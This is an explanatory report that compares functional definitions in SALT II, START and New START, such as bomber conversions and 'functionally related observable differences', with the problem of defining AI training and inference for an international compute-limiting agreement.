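# Functional definitions in arms control treaties as precedents for defining AI training

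## Why an agreement on AI would have to define training

A functional definition classifies a thing by what it does or can do, rather than by its name or appearance. Arms control negotiators have needed such definitions because much military equipment also has permitted uses. A centrifuge plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, and a chemical used to make ballpoint ink is also used to make mustard gas. Banning the equipment or the chemical would also block the permitted uses, so negotiators have tried to describe the forbidden activity itself, in terms that a suspicious rival could check.

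An international agreement to limit AI training would face the same difficulty. Companies train AI models on the same chips they use to run finished models for customers, and few people want to stop the second use, so the agreement would have to define training. No such agreement exists, but researchers have published drafts, and in 2026 senior people at the leading AI companies began asking for ways to slow development down.

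### Training, inference and the chips that do both

An AI model consists of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training is the automated process that sets these weights, which number from hundreds of billions to trillions, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The paper is a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that favours halting the advance towards AI far smarter than people.

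A language model is trained in small steps. In each step, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Software compares the prediction with the real token, works backwards through the model to find which way each weight should move to reduce the error, and moves them all slightly. A training run is a computation that adjusts a model's weights, by this or another method, to improve its performance. Developers call the first, large-scale stage pre-training and any later training post-training. In post-training, a developer might have the model attempt thousands of programming problems, grade the attempts, and adjust the weights towards what worked. Inference means running a model to produce output without changing its weights, as when a chatbot answers a question. Training and inference overlap, because every training step begins with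 the same forward calculation as inference, and generating attempts during post-training takes a great deal of inference.

The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes, essentially additions and multiplications. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, while inference takes about two because it has no backward pass.

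Suppose a company owns 1,000 H100s, an AI chip made by NVIDIA. Each can manage perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so the cluster gets through 10²⁴ in about 29 days. In March the company trains a model with 70 billion weights on 2.4 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

Suppose a company trains a model in March using 10²⁴ operations, then serves the finished model to users from the same machines in April. If the chips work equally hard, they perform another 10²⁴ operations in April and process about seven trillion tokens of questions and answers. The building, the chips and the number of operations are the same in both months, but the model's weights change only in March. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, states would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, so a slightly larger March run would violate the agreement, while the April work is the kind of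 use the draft is meant to preserve.

### The calls to pace AI development

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its website lists 1,171 signatories, slightly fewer than the count in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), published a day after the statement. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning development in which AI systems do the research.

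They did not define pacing. In November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what the word meant or how to implement it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives one proposed definition, which is moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear within a given jurisdiction. This defines pacing by capability but doesn't specify which activities a government would have to restrict.

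On 30 November, Amodei (2026) gave more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined US legislation built on five principles, including a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve their successors. Lifland (2026) quotes the central passages in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Companies would have to complete a risk assessment each time they began training a new frontier model, and the government could block training that posed an unacceptable risk. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, nobody could use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Amodei accepts that AI models already do mundane work on their successors, such as writing code to filter data, but thinks that a model building its successor with no human involvement would be dangerous. The law needs what Amodei calls "a principled way to draw a line" between these two cases.

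Anthropic has meanwhile adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period and delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). How much the pre-training delay achieves is disputed, partly because of disagreement over what a halt to "training" covers. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, used a forecasting model to estimate that delaying pre-training while other research continues postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. In the same model, a 14-day waiting period kept up throughout the period of fastest progress delays the full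 automation of AI research by about two weeks. Both figures come from this one model, and Lifland thinks the first is somewhat too low. Even so, a limit that covered only pre-training could prove weak.

Amodei's plan is for domestic law and rejects a pause, but several treaty proposals are stricter. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, some of which set a threshold in units of computation. The MIRI draft would require approval and monitoring for training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and would require states to move any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s into a monitored facility. According to Scher and colleagues, monitoring there would start with finding out whether the chips are training new models or running existing ones, so the definition of training would be in use from the first day.

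### Four ways of defining what a text limits

A legal text can define what it covers by naming items, setting a physical quantity, describing a function or capability, or specifying a purpose, and the rules air travellers meet between check-in and customs use all four methods.

| Way of defining | At the airport | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A list of named items | No box cutters or ice axes in hand luggage | Something new is allowed until somebody amends the list |
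| A physical quantity | No container of liquid above 100 millilitres | The number only stands in for the danger, and people can divide a larger amount |
| A function or capability | No object capable of causing serious injury | Nearly anything qualifies on some test, so officials must choose the test |
| An intended purpose | Wine for the traveller's own use, but not for resale | The purpose is in the traveller's head, and can change after customs |

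Proposals for AI draw on all of these approaches. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect verifiers to begin with something like a list, designating certain chips as "AI chips" and excluding the rest, as US export controls do. Such a list needs constant updating. The export controls also rely on performance limits, and NVIDIA responded to the first round, in 2022, with chips that fell just below them.

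The FLOP threshold is a quantity and has the same defects as the 100-millilitre rule. Because algorithms and data improve, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations a few years from now will be more capable than one trained with 10²⁴ today, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated. A cheater could also split one large run across many small sites. The MIRI draft's cap on unmonitored clusters partly addresses this, because at the rate assumed above, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

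A limit on computation also has to specify which computation counts. If the company with 1,000 chips faced only a limit of 10²⁴ operations a month, operations used to serve customers would count the same as those used for training. A limit on training therefore needs a definition of training. *Article II* of one treaty text gives a functional definition, under which a training run is any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters. This definition is based on what the computation does to the weights. Lifland and Halstead instead read "pacing" in terms of what the resulting model can do, which is closer to the reason for concern but requires someone to test the model. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged the science of such tests to be at an early stage.

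Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days is a purpose test, a definition that bans or allows the same item depending on its intended use. During that period, a new model could write software for a bank but not software that improves the next model, although some code would serve both purposes.

### Treaty vocabulary

In arms control, national technical means are the satellites and other remote sensors that a state uses to check another state's compliance without needing its permission. In several Cold War agreements, the two sides promised not to interfere with each other's sensors or deliberately hide things from them. Such sensors would be of limited use for AI. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres down to about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, by their cooling equipment. The company in the example, with a tenth as many chips, might escape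 notice. Even if it were found, a photograph of its cooling equipment would not show whether the company was doing what it did in March or what it did in April.

On-site inspections can be routine visits to declared sites or challenge inspections, which are made at short notice because one state suspects a violation. At a data centre, inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin doing this at once, given access. Finding out what the chips are computing requires more intrusion, and the owners have commercial and military secrets to protect.

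An agreed statement is a negotiated text, attached to a treaty, that specifies how a term or provision applies. Delegations write one when a word in the main text could be read in two ways and they want to rule one out. It keeps the treaty short by putting the difficult definitions in an annex.

Questions also come up after a treaty is signed. The parties can raise doubts about compliance and work out procedures in a consultative commission, a standing body whose delegates usually meet in private and act by agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union created one in 1972. The MIRI draft contains a stronger institution. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a technical body could update most definitions by itself, subject to a veto by an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. The technical body's director-general could change key thresholds in an emergency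 for up to thirty days before needing the council's approval. MIRI's reason is that AI develops quickly and the thresholds would have to keep up.

### Coverage and checking

A good definition covers the right things and lets another state check it, but a definition can do one without the other. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, calls these qualities accuracy and verifiability and argues that they generally trade off. Finke is discussing the conditions for relaxing an agreement on AI, but the same tension applies to defining what the agreement limits.

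A cap on how many chips a country may own is comparatively easy to check. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a verifier could ask for declarations of ownership and then look only for large undeclared clusters. But the cap is too broad, because the same chips can train a model one month and run customer service the next, and it restricts both uses. A ban on "training dangerous models" targets what people fear but is harder to check, because two governments could argue for years over whether it covers a given model.

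A limit on training compute lies in between. Scher and Thiergart use it as a proxy because they think agreement on the safety of particular models is out of reach for now, but they concede that the size of a pre-training run only sometimes indicates risk. They add that future agreements may have to cover post-training or inference instead. The limit is also hard to verify, because inspectors have to distinguish one use of the chips from another while the owner may be trying to deceive them. External measurements of power consumption would probably not be enough. A data centre could log all its chips' work and let inspectors re-run a sample, but this would require a computing facility that both sides trust.

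Scher and Thiergart find changes to the hardware especially promising. In large-scale training, groups of chips must constantly exchange gradients, the data that show how to adjust each weight, and this takes far more bandwidth than sending text to users. Engineers could give a group of, say, 128 chips fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to everything else. The chips could still answer users but could no longer contribute efficiently to a large training run. An inspector would need physical access to confirm the arrangement but would not have to read the owner's code.

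## Heavy bombers in SALT II: functionally related observable differences

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, the second Strategic Arms Limitation Talks treaty, in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1979) gives the text with its agreed statements. The treaty limited each side to a combined total of 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 during 1981. The United States declared 573 heavy bombers and the Soviet Union 156. Each aircraft counted as a heavy bomber left room for one fewer missile launcher, so both governments wanted to exclude aircraft with other jobs.

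This was awkward because air forces adapt one airframe to several jobs. The Soviet Union had 31 tankers of the same Myasishchev type as one of its heavy bombers, and its Tu-142 anti-submarine aircraft was a version of the Tu-95 bomber. From above, a tanker can look much like the bomber it came from. Each side could check the other's aircraft only with satellites and other national technical means, as a history of the treaty from the Federation of American Scientists explains. Neither had a right to inspect the other's airfields, so a rule for telling tankers from bombers had to work largely on photographs from orbit.

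### What counted as a heavy bomber

Article II(3) combines a list with tests of function. It first names the heavy bombers of the time: the American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev. An attached understanding gives the American names for the Soviet aircraft, Bear and Bison, to prevent later disputes about which aircraft the list meant.

A list cannot cover bombers built after it is written, so the article defines future types by function. A new type counts if it could carry out a heavy bomber's mission in a manner "similar or superior" to that of the listed aircraft. The treaty does not define that mission, and the article sets no range, payload or speed for bombers. For land-based intercontinental missiles, by contrast, it specifies a range above 5,500 kilometres, which is the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the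 north-western border of the continental Soviet Union. An agreed statement left the criteria for bombers to the Standing Consultative Commission, a body the two countries had created in 1972, whose delegates would judge new types case by case.

The article also covers any type of bomber equipped for cruise missiles (pilotless weapons that fly like aeroplanes) with a range above 600 kilometres. The bomber's own range is irrelevant, so a medium bomber that could never reach the other country would count as heavy if equipped this way. A parallel clause on ballistic missiles launched from aircraft had little immediate effect because neither side had such missiles.

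SALT II defines a bomber as an aeroplane of a type "initially constructed to be equipped for bombs or missiles". A cargo plane would fall outside this definition even if it carried cruise missiles. Article VIII closes this gap by forbidding both sides to convert other aircraft to carry long-range cruise missiles or perform a heavy bomber's mission. As an exception, each side may use up to 16 aircraft for testing.

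### Functionally related observable differences

Because these rules cover whole types, they would have counted the Soviet tankers as bombers. The Fourth Agreed Statement treats every bomber of a covered type as a heavy bomber by default, but excludes any aeroplane with "functionally related observable differences" indicating that it cannot perform a heavy bomber's mission.

Another attached text, the First Common Understanding, defines functionally related observable differences as differences in an aeroplane's observable features that indicate whether it can perform the mission. The differences must also be verifiable by national technical means. Where that is difficult, the owner may take "cooperative measures" to help, which might mean parking the aircraft in the open at an agreed time.

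Suppose an air force converts a bomber into a tanker. A satellite could see white paint, but the paint would not stop the aircraft from dropping bombs. Removing the bomb-release equipment would stop it, but a satellite could not see the change. Closing the bomb bay with a permanent panel and removing any external bomb racks would probably qualify as functionally related observable differences, because these changes are visible and affect the aircraft's ability to drop bombs. The treaty does not list acceptable changes, so the owner could choose which to make.

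The test concerns what an aircraft can do, regardless of its purpose. A tanker counts as a bomber unless a visible feature indicates that it cannot drop bombs, even if its crew has never trained to do so and its government has no plan to ask them to.

The same test applied to later conversions. The signed documents in The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* include an understanding that the commission would agree procedures for removing converted bombers from the totals, and that these procedures had to be based on functionally related observable differences. Most of the 16 test aircraft, by contrast, needed visible features to show that they could carry the missiles, which distinguished them from otherwise identical aircraft that could not.

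Writers often credit the phrase to START, the 1991 treaty that followed, but START's own term is "distinguishable".

### The weaker test for existing bombers

SALT II uses a weaker test to determine whether an aircraft of one of the four listed bomber types counts as equipped for long-range cruise missiles or air-launched ballistic missiles. This test requires only "externally observable differences", which need not relate to function. An oddly shaped fairing on the wing would be enough, even if it had no effect on what the aircraft could carry.

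The treaty gives no reason for the concession, but it may be that a B-52 counted towards the 2,400 ceiling with or without cruise missiles. The missiles affected only whether it also counted towards a lower ceiling of 1,320, which covered bombers with long-range cruise missiles and launchers for missiles with several warheads that can each strike a separate target.

In June 1979 the United States declared 1,046 of those launchers and three bombers with cruise missiles, although the ceiling left room for 274 such bombers. If equipping some B-52s with cruise missiles had made the whole heavy bomber force count, the total would have risen to about 1,600, and the United States would have had to give up missiles to get back under the ceiling. To avoid this under the stricter test, the US Air Force would have had to alter hundreds of B-52s so that they visibly could not carry cruise missiles. Under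 the weaker test, it could add a distinctive feature to the bombers that carried cruise missiles and leave the others unchanged.

The weaker test is easier to cheat because a satellite might miss an unmarked B-52 that a government had equipped with cruise missiles. But the aircraft would already count toward the main total, so the government would gain less than by passing off a bomber as a tanker. The CIA's *SALT II and U.S. Strategic Safeguards*, a 1979 statement with objections to other parts of the treaty, describes externally observable differences as helpful for telling systems apart.

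### The Myasishchev tankers and the Tu-142

The 31 Myasishchev tankers are an example of the stricter test. The Myasishchev was on the list, so each tanker would count as a heavy bomber unless it had the required differences. In 1979 the tankers evidently lacked differences that satisfied both sides, because the parties wrote a separate understanding about them. Under it, the Soviet Union would give all 31 tankers functionally related observable differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force, indicating that they could not perform a heavy bomber's mission. The tankers mattered because they equalled a fifth of the heavy bomber force the Soviet Union had declared.

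The negotiators handled the Tu-142 differently. Under the Fifth Agreed Statement, Tu-142s "in their current configuration", which was for anti-submarine warfare, are a different type from the listed heavy bombers. The Fourth Agreed Statement therefore does not apply to them, and the Soviet Union did not have to modify any.

Exempting an aircraft by name requires nothing of its owner, but gives the other side less to check. If the Soviet Union had refitted a Tu-142 to drop nuclear bombs, the aircraft would have lost its exemption because it would no longer have been in its current configuration. The agreed statement does not specify what visible sign would reveal this. It also permits the Soviet Union to improve the Tu-142 as an anti-submarine aircraft, so some changes in its appearance would not have meant that it had become a bomber. The statement adds that it sets no precedent for other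 aircraft, which suggests that both sides knew they were making an exception.

### The Backfire dispute

The mission standard did not settle whether the Tupolev-22M, which NATO called the Backfire, was a heavy bomber. An American satellite photographed the swing-wing bomber at a factory in Kazan in August 1969, according to The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy*, and it entered service in 1974. It was well suited to attacking Western Europe and ships at sea. American officials disagreed with the Soviet Union, and with one another, about whether it was also a weapon against the United States.

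In February 1975 the Soviet delegation presented a draft treaty that left out the Backfire, but the American draft of March included it among the Soviet heavy bombers. *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* (Croker, 1980), a US Air Force colonel's case study for a State Department seminar, describes the dispute that followed. The Americans argued for counting the aircraft because of its capability. Several studies concluded that a Backfire could reach the United States without refuelling if it flew high, made a one-way trip and landed in a friendly third country. It also had a probe for refuelling in flight. Throughout the talks, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, wanted it included in the total for these reasons.

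The Soviet Union based its case on the Backfire's role. Its negotiators described the aircraft as a medium-range bomber, and Brezhnev assured two American administrations that it was not a heavy one. Soviet deployments were consistent with this account. The Soviet Union divided the aircraft about equally between its long-range air force and its navy, and it never built up the tanker fleet that regular flights to America would have needed.

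Each side had other reasons for its choice of definition. *The Soviet Backfire Bomber*, a paper from the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, recounts that in 1969 the Soviet Union wanted "strategic" to cover any weapon that could hit the other country's homeland, wherever the weapon was based. That definition would have covered American aircraft stationed in Europe and also a Backfire able to reach the United States, but by 1975 the Soviet Union was arguing from the Backfire's intended role. American officials worried that if they insisted on including the Backfire, the Soviet Union would again demand limits on the American aircraft in Europe.

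The American delegation tried to write a better definition of "heavy bomber". In early 1975 it set up a working group to define this and other terms. By May the group's debates had become so bitter that the head of the delegation, U. Alexis Johnson, told it to stop trying to define "heavy bomber".

American agencies disagreed about the bomber's range, even though by the mid-1970s American satellites could pick out details smaller than 30 centimetres. Analysts measured the fuselage, estimated how much fuel would fit inside, and combined this with assumptions about the engines and the flight path to calculate a range. In 1976 the CIA estimated 3,525 to 4,150 nautical miles, and the Air Force estimated 5,400. An intelligence officer wrote that the answers were "determined to a large extent by the assumptions with which one starts".

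After the Cold War the true figure turned out to be about 3,700 nautical miles, near the bottom of the CIA's estimate. In the late 1970s two journalists at the magazine *Flight International* used a grainy published photograph to estimate that the aircraft carried 50 tonnes of fuel. A Tupolev fact sheet later gave 54. Observers could therefore infer a good deal about capability from the outside of the aircraft, but this took several calculations, and an interested party could dispute any of them.

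Even if the negotiators had agreed on the Backfire's range, they would still have had to decide whether to assume a return flight and refuelling in the air. A missile needs only one range figure because it does not return. The Backfire's true range is about 6,800 kilometres, which exceeds the 5,500 that the treaty used for missiles, but it could fly out only 3,400 kilometres if it had to return.

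The two sides settled the question of the Soviet Backfire bomber outside the treaty. On 16 June 1979 Brezhnev handed Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union did not intend to give the Backfire an intercontinental capability, by refuelling in flight or otherwise, and would not increase its rate of production. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, at first refused to confirm the rate, but Brezhnev then confirmed that it would not exceed 30 a year. Carter replied that the United States regarded these commitments as essential to the treaty.

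The statement replaced the mission standard with a declared intention and a production rate, and only the production rate was easy to check. American photographic analysts later put production at 30.5 aircraft for the year to July 1983. A draft report from the Senate Armed Services Committee called the promise about capability false, because the aircraft already had the capabilities that the Soviet Union promised to withhold. The Foreign Relations Committee wanted the Soviet Union to agree that Brezhnev's assurances were legally binding. It rejected an amendment that would have counted each Backfire as three-quarters of a strategic delivery vehicle and each American FB-111, a smaller bomber, as half of one.

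### An unratified treaty

After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate majority leader on 3 January 1980 to delay consideration of SALT II. The full Senate never voted on the treaty, and the United States never ratified it. Both governments still said in 1980 that they would comply as long as the other did. Ronald Reagan accused the Soviet Union of violations in 1984 and 1985 but continued this policy until 26 May 1986. By then, the two countries had professed to observe the treaty for about six years, slightly past its planned expiry at the end of 1985. The deadline for the Myasishchev tankers was to be counted from the treaty's entry into force, which never happened, so the deadline never took legal effect.

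### The technique in general terms

The drafters assumed that every item of a covered type belonged to a broad category. The owner could take an item out of that category by changing it in a way that indicated it could no longer do what worried the other side, as long as the other side could see the change with its own sensors. Under this method, nobody has to prove what an owner intends, and the owner can keep using the equipment for its permitted job.

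The method works only when a capability depends on a visible part that the owner can remove. A bomber carries its bombs in a bay that opens through the fuselage or on external racks, and the owner of a tanker can visibly remove both. Range is harder to verify this way because it depends on fuel and engines inside the aircraft, and on tankers that may be parked elsewhere. The method also depends on how well the capability is defined. A tanker with nowhere to carry a bomb clearly cannot perform a heavy bomber's mission, however that mission is defined, but whether an aircraft near the boundary qualifies depends on the exact definition.

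When the negotiators could find no reliable visible difference, they sometimes dropped the distinction and accepted a broader limit. The Soviet SS-16, an intercontinental missile, appeared to share components with the shorter-range SS-20, and American officials expected their deployments to be very hard to tell apart, so the treaty banned the SS-16. Cruise missiles raised a similar problem, because the same casing can hold a conventional or a nuclear warhead. As Croker recounts, Carter had wanted to exempt conventionally armed American cruise missiles from the limits. He gave this up in late 1978, after his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, asked how anyone would know that the cruise missiles on a Backfire were conventional.

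## Converted bombers under START and New START

George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, in Moscow on 31 July 1991. Unlike SALT II, it let each side send inspectors to the other's airfields. An inspector can stand under an aircraft and look into its weapons bay, so the negotiators could accept differences that would not show up in satellite images. They replaced SALT II's "functionally related observable differences" with a new term, "distinguishable".

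START gave both governments good reason to convert bombers. It limited each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. Under its counting rules, an American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles generally counted as ten warheads, a bomber equipped for other nuclear weapons counted as one, and a bomber equipped only for conventional weapons counted as none. Two B-52s could therefore differ by ten warheads in the treaty's count, so the other side had to be able to tell them apart.

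### A hidden change and a visible mark

Two items are distinguishable under START if they are different based on "the totality of functional differences and external differences" between them. These differences must be observable by national technical means or, if the inspecting side thinks such observations may be inconclusive, visible to inspectors during a visit. Besides bombers, the term applies to long-range cruise missiles, missile canisters and mobile launchers.

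The word "totality" leaves it unclear whether an external difference alone would be enough. According to the official American commentary, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, a functional difference must exist in every case, because only that makes one item truly different from another. If that difference is inside the item, the owner must also provide an external one.

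Suppose an air force makes a bomber unable to use nuclear weapons by removing a box behind a panel. Under START, it could meet the definition by also fitting a small fin to the tail. The fin would not change what the aircraft could do, but it would mark the aircraft as lacking the box, and inspectors could check that the mark was accurate.

SALT II had required a single feature that both limited the aircraft and showed up in a photograph. START let the owner use a separate feature for each purpose. Verification therefore relied more on inspection, since a fin by itself is no better evidence than white paint that an aircraft has been limited. The external feature only had to be visible to inspectors, and the owner did not have to make sure that the other side's satellites could detect it or park the aircraft within their view.

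### "Not equipped"

START sorts heavy bombers largely by the weapons they are equipped to carry, so the negotiators also had to define "not equipped." Under the Seventeenth Agreed Statement, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements*, a bomber is not equipped for a particular kind of weapon if "the necessary distinguishing features" confirm it. Each side chooses the features for its own aircraft. If the other side considers them insufficient, it may raise the issue in START's consultative commission, the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission.

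This arrangement favours the owner. The American commentary describes only an implicit obligation to make the features "meaningful", and the commission had no neutral member who could rule on whether a feature qualified. Still, there were practical reasons to leave the choice to the owner. Its engineers know which parts they can remove without making the aircraft unfit for its permitted work, and an agreed list of changes would have needed revision for each new model.

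The American legal analysis *START I* describes "distinguishability exhibitions", at which the owner showed the other side one bomber of each type and category. Inspectors confirmed the distinguishing features and used them to identify aircraft on later visits. Each side also had to exhibit every aircraft that it had initially declared as non-nuclear, as a trainer or as a "former heavy bomber", a category that covered tankers and reconnaissance aircraft.

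The START negotiators also had to deal with the aircraft that had troubled the SALT II negotiators. They classed every Myasishchev as a former heavy bomber except three that the Soviet Union had converted to carry oversized cargo, which they left out of the totals. They again exempted the Tu-142 by name, together with 37 aircraft of another Tu-95 variant. Even with inspectors available, the two governments found it easier to settle some cases by listing the aircraft.

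### The conversion procedure

The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items*, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, set the rules for converting a bomber. The work had to take place at a declared facility, and its extent depended on which weapons the bomber would no longer carry. If these were long-range nuclear cruise missiles, the owner had to modify every weapons bay equipped for them so that it could no longer hold them. The owner also had to remove or modify every external joint that held the missiles or their pylons, the mountings from which missiles hang. If the bomber would no longer carry any nuclear weapons, the same requirements applied to every bay and joint for nuclear weapons. A bomber converted into a trainer or a tanker could keep no means of carrying any weapon for use against surface targets.

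The protocol specifies the required result but lets the owner choose the method. It does not explain how to make a bay unable to carry a nuclear missile while keeping it usable for a conventional missile of about the same size.

After the conversion work, nobody could fly the aircraft until the other side had had a chance to inspect it. The owner moved it directly to a viewing site, where the other side had 20 days from its arrival to carry out an inspection. The aircraft changed category when the inspection ended, or after 20 days if there was none. The leader of the inspection team and an escort from the host country signed a factual report that recorded only what the team had observed. Officials judged compliance later in their own capital.

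The protocol contains no procedure for conversion in the other direction, from an ordinary nuclear bomber to one equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles. The American lawyers explained that procedures were needed only when a side was reducing its count, because a side gains nothing by pretending to have more warheads than it has. The one restriction was that a bomber previously equipped for these missiles could not be equipped for them again.

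Scrapping a bomber was far more drastic than converting one. The owner had to cut off the tail at a place that was obviously not an assembly joint, remove the wings, cut the rest of the fuselage in two and normally leave the pieces in the open for 90 days. The negotiators had reason to worry that scrapped equipment would be repaired. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union had shortened its SS-23 missile launchers and then welded sections back on to some of the vehicles. START therefore prohibited attaching anything that would lengthen the chassis of a scrapped launcher. A converted bomber had to remain able to fly, so its owner could not do anything this drastic to it.

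### What New START changed

START expired on 5 December 2009. Its successor, New START, entered into force on 5 February 2011 and gave the United States and Russia seven years to meet three limits: 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. A deployed nuclear bomber counted as one towards each limit, and a converted bomber counted towards none. The official American commentary, the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, shows that the rules for conversion were looser than they had been under START.

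| | START | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Where the owner converts a bomber | A designated conversion facility | Any declared facility |
| What the conversion must achieve | Bays and joints incapable of carrying the weapons | A bomber incapable of employing nuclear weapons |
| How the owner may do it | Changes to bays and external joints | One of two listed procedures, or a new one of the owner's own |
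| How long the other side has to inspect | 20 days | 30 days |

New START changed the word "carrying" in START's standard to "employing". An aircraft that can lift a nuclear missile but cannot arm it would have trouble meeting START's standard, because its bays could still carry the missile. It could meet New START's standard, because its crew could not employ the missile without arming it.

The right to devise new procedures also shifted power towards the owner. The owner had to notify the other side of a new procedure and demonstrate it if asked. The other side could raise questions in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the successor to START's commission. But the owner did not have to wait for the commission to finish discussing the procedure before using it, so it could convert a whole fleet before the other side had accepted the method.

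New START kept START's definition of "distinguishable" almost word for word, but the American commentary on it omits the earlier sentence requiring a functional difference in every case. For scrapped mobile missile launchers, the difference that satellites had to recognise was a paint scheme. This was less lax than it sounds, because the owner had already disabled the vehicles by other means and the paint only identified them.

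### The B-1B and the B-52H

The United States applied these rules to two types of bomber. It removed the B-1B from the nuclear force completely. According to the US Air Force, technicians welded a metal sleeve into attachment points for the cruise missile pylons to prevent anyone from fitting them. They also removed two cable connectors in each weapons bay so that a nuclear weapon there could not receive the signal to prepare it for use.

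New START required the United States to exhibit a converted B-1B within a year and record its distinguishing features. Once the United States had converted its last B-1B, the type would no longer be subject to the treaty's limits, and its two bases would be removed from the list of declared facilities. Russia kept the right to one inspection a year at one of the two bases, where its inspectors could choose up to three aircraft and check that they still could not use nuclear weapons. Converting a whole type simplifies inspections because inspectors do not have to distinguish converted B-1Bs from unconverted ones.

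The B-52H was harder because the United States wanted to keep some of the fleet nuclear. New START generally prohibited basing nuclear and conventional bombers together, but an agreed statement made an exception for bombers of the same type. American negotiators made clear that they would use this exception for the B-52H. At such a base, Russian inspectors could choose at most two converted bombers per inspection.

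Suppose a base had 15 converted B-52Hs and the Air Force had secretly restored three. Inspectors who picked two at random would have a 37 per cent chance of picking at least one restored bomber, and about a 60 per cent chance over two such visits. Those odds are reasonable for deterring a cheat, but they hold only if inspectors would recognise a restored bomber when they looked at it.

*After New START* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026) reports that the Air Force converted 41 B-52Hs, starting by September 2015 and finishing by March 2017. Thirty of them are in the active fleet, ten are in long-term storage, and one was lost in an accident.

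TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* quotes a 2018 Russian letter that describes the conversion work. Technicians removed the "nuclear code enabling switch" and an interconnection box, and fitted a plate to stop anyone from reinstalling the switch. They also removed the related cable connectors and capped bundles of wires. Judging by its name, the switch was part of the equipment a crew would use to unlock a nuclear weapon with a code.

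These changes are small for an aircraft of that size, probably because the converted bombers still had to carry conventional bombs and missiles. A tanker can do without a bomb bay, but a conventional B-52H needs its bays and pylons, so the Air Force could not close them off. The two kinds of B-52H differed mostly in the electronics that only a nuclear weapon uses. In general, the closer the permitted job is to the forbidden one, the less equipment there is to remove and the harder it is for an outsider to see that it is gone.

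The converted aircraft look different from outside. TWZ reports that a nuclear-capable B-52H now has a prominent antenna on each side of the rear fuselage. Private researchers can use features like this to tell the two kinds apart. In a visual guide for the Nautilus Institute, a think tank, they used open sources to classify each bomber in the active fleet as nuclear-capable or conventional. They also showed that the Air Force had sent both kinds to the same British base in 2022. Outsiders can therefore tell which bombers the United States says it has converted, but they have to trust somebody else about the electronics.

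### The Russian complaint and the American reply

On 5 February 2018, the day New START's limits took effect, Russia formally notified the United States that it "cannot confirm that these strategic arms have been rendered incapable" of their nuclear role. The complaint covered the 41 B-52Hs and 56 launch tubes for Trident missiles, four on each of 14 American submarines. Whether these 97 items counted mattered because they equalled about an eighth of the 800 launchers and bombers each side could have.

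Submarine launch tubes raised the same difficulty as the bombers. Under START, a country that wanted to remove submarine launchers from its total had to cut the missile section or the tubes out of the hull. New START let it convert individual tubes and leave them in the submarine, which could still carry missiles in its other tubes. The country had to exhibit a converted tube next to an unconverted one, and inspectors could look at converted tubes on later visits.

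Scappatura and Tanter think Russia objected to the bombers because of electronic equipment in the weapons bay, since the treaty gave inspectors no way to assess whether it worked. Russian officials accepted that they could check whether the Americans had followed the conversion procedure, but argued that looking at the aircraft could not establish that the conversion was irreversible.

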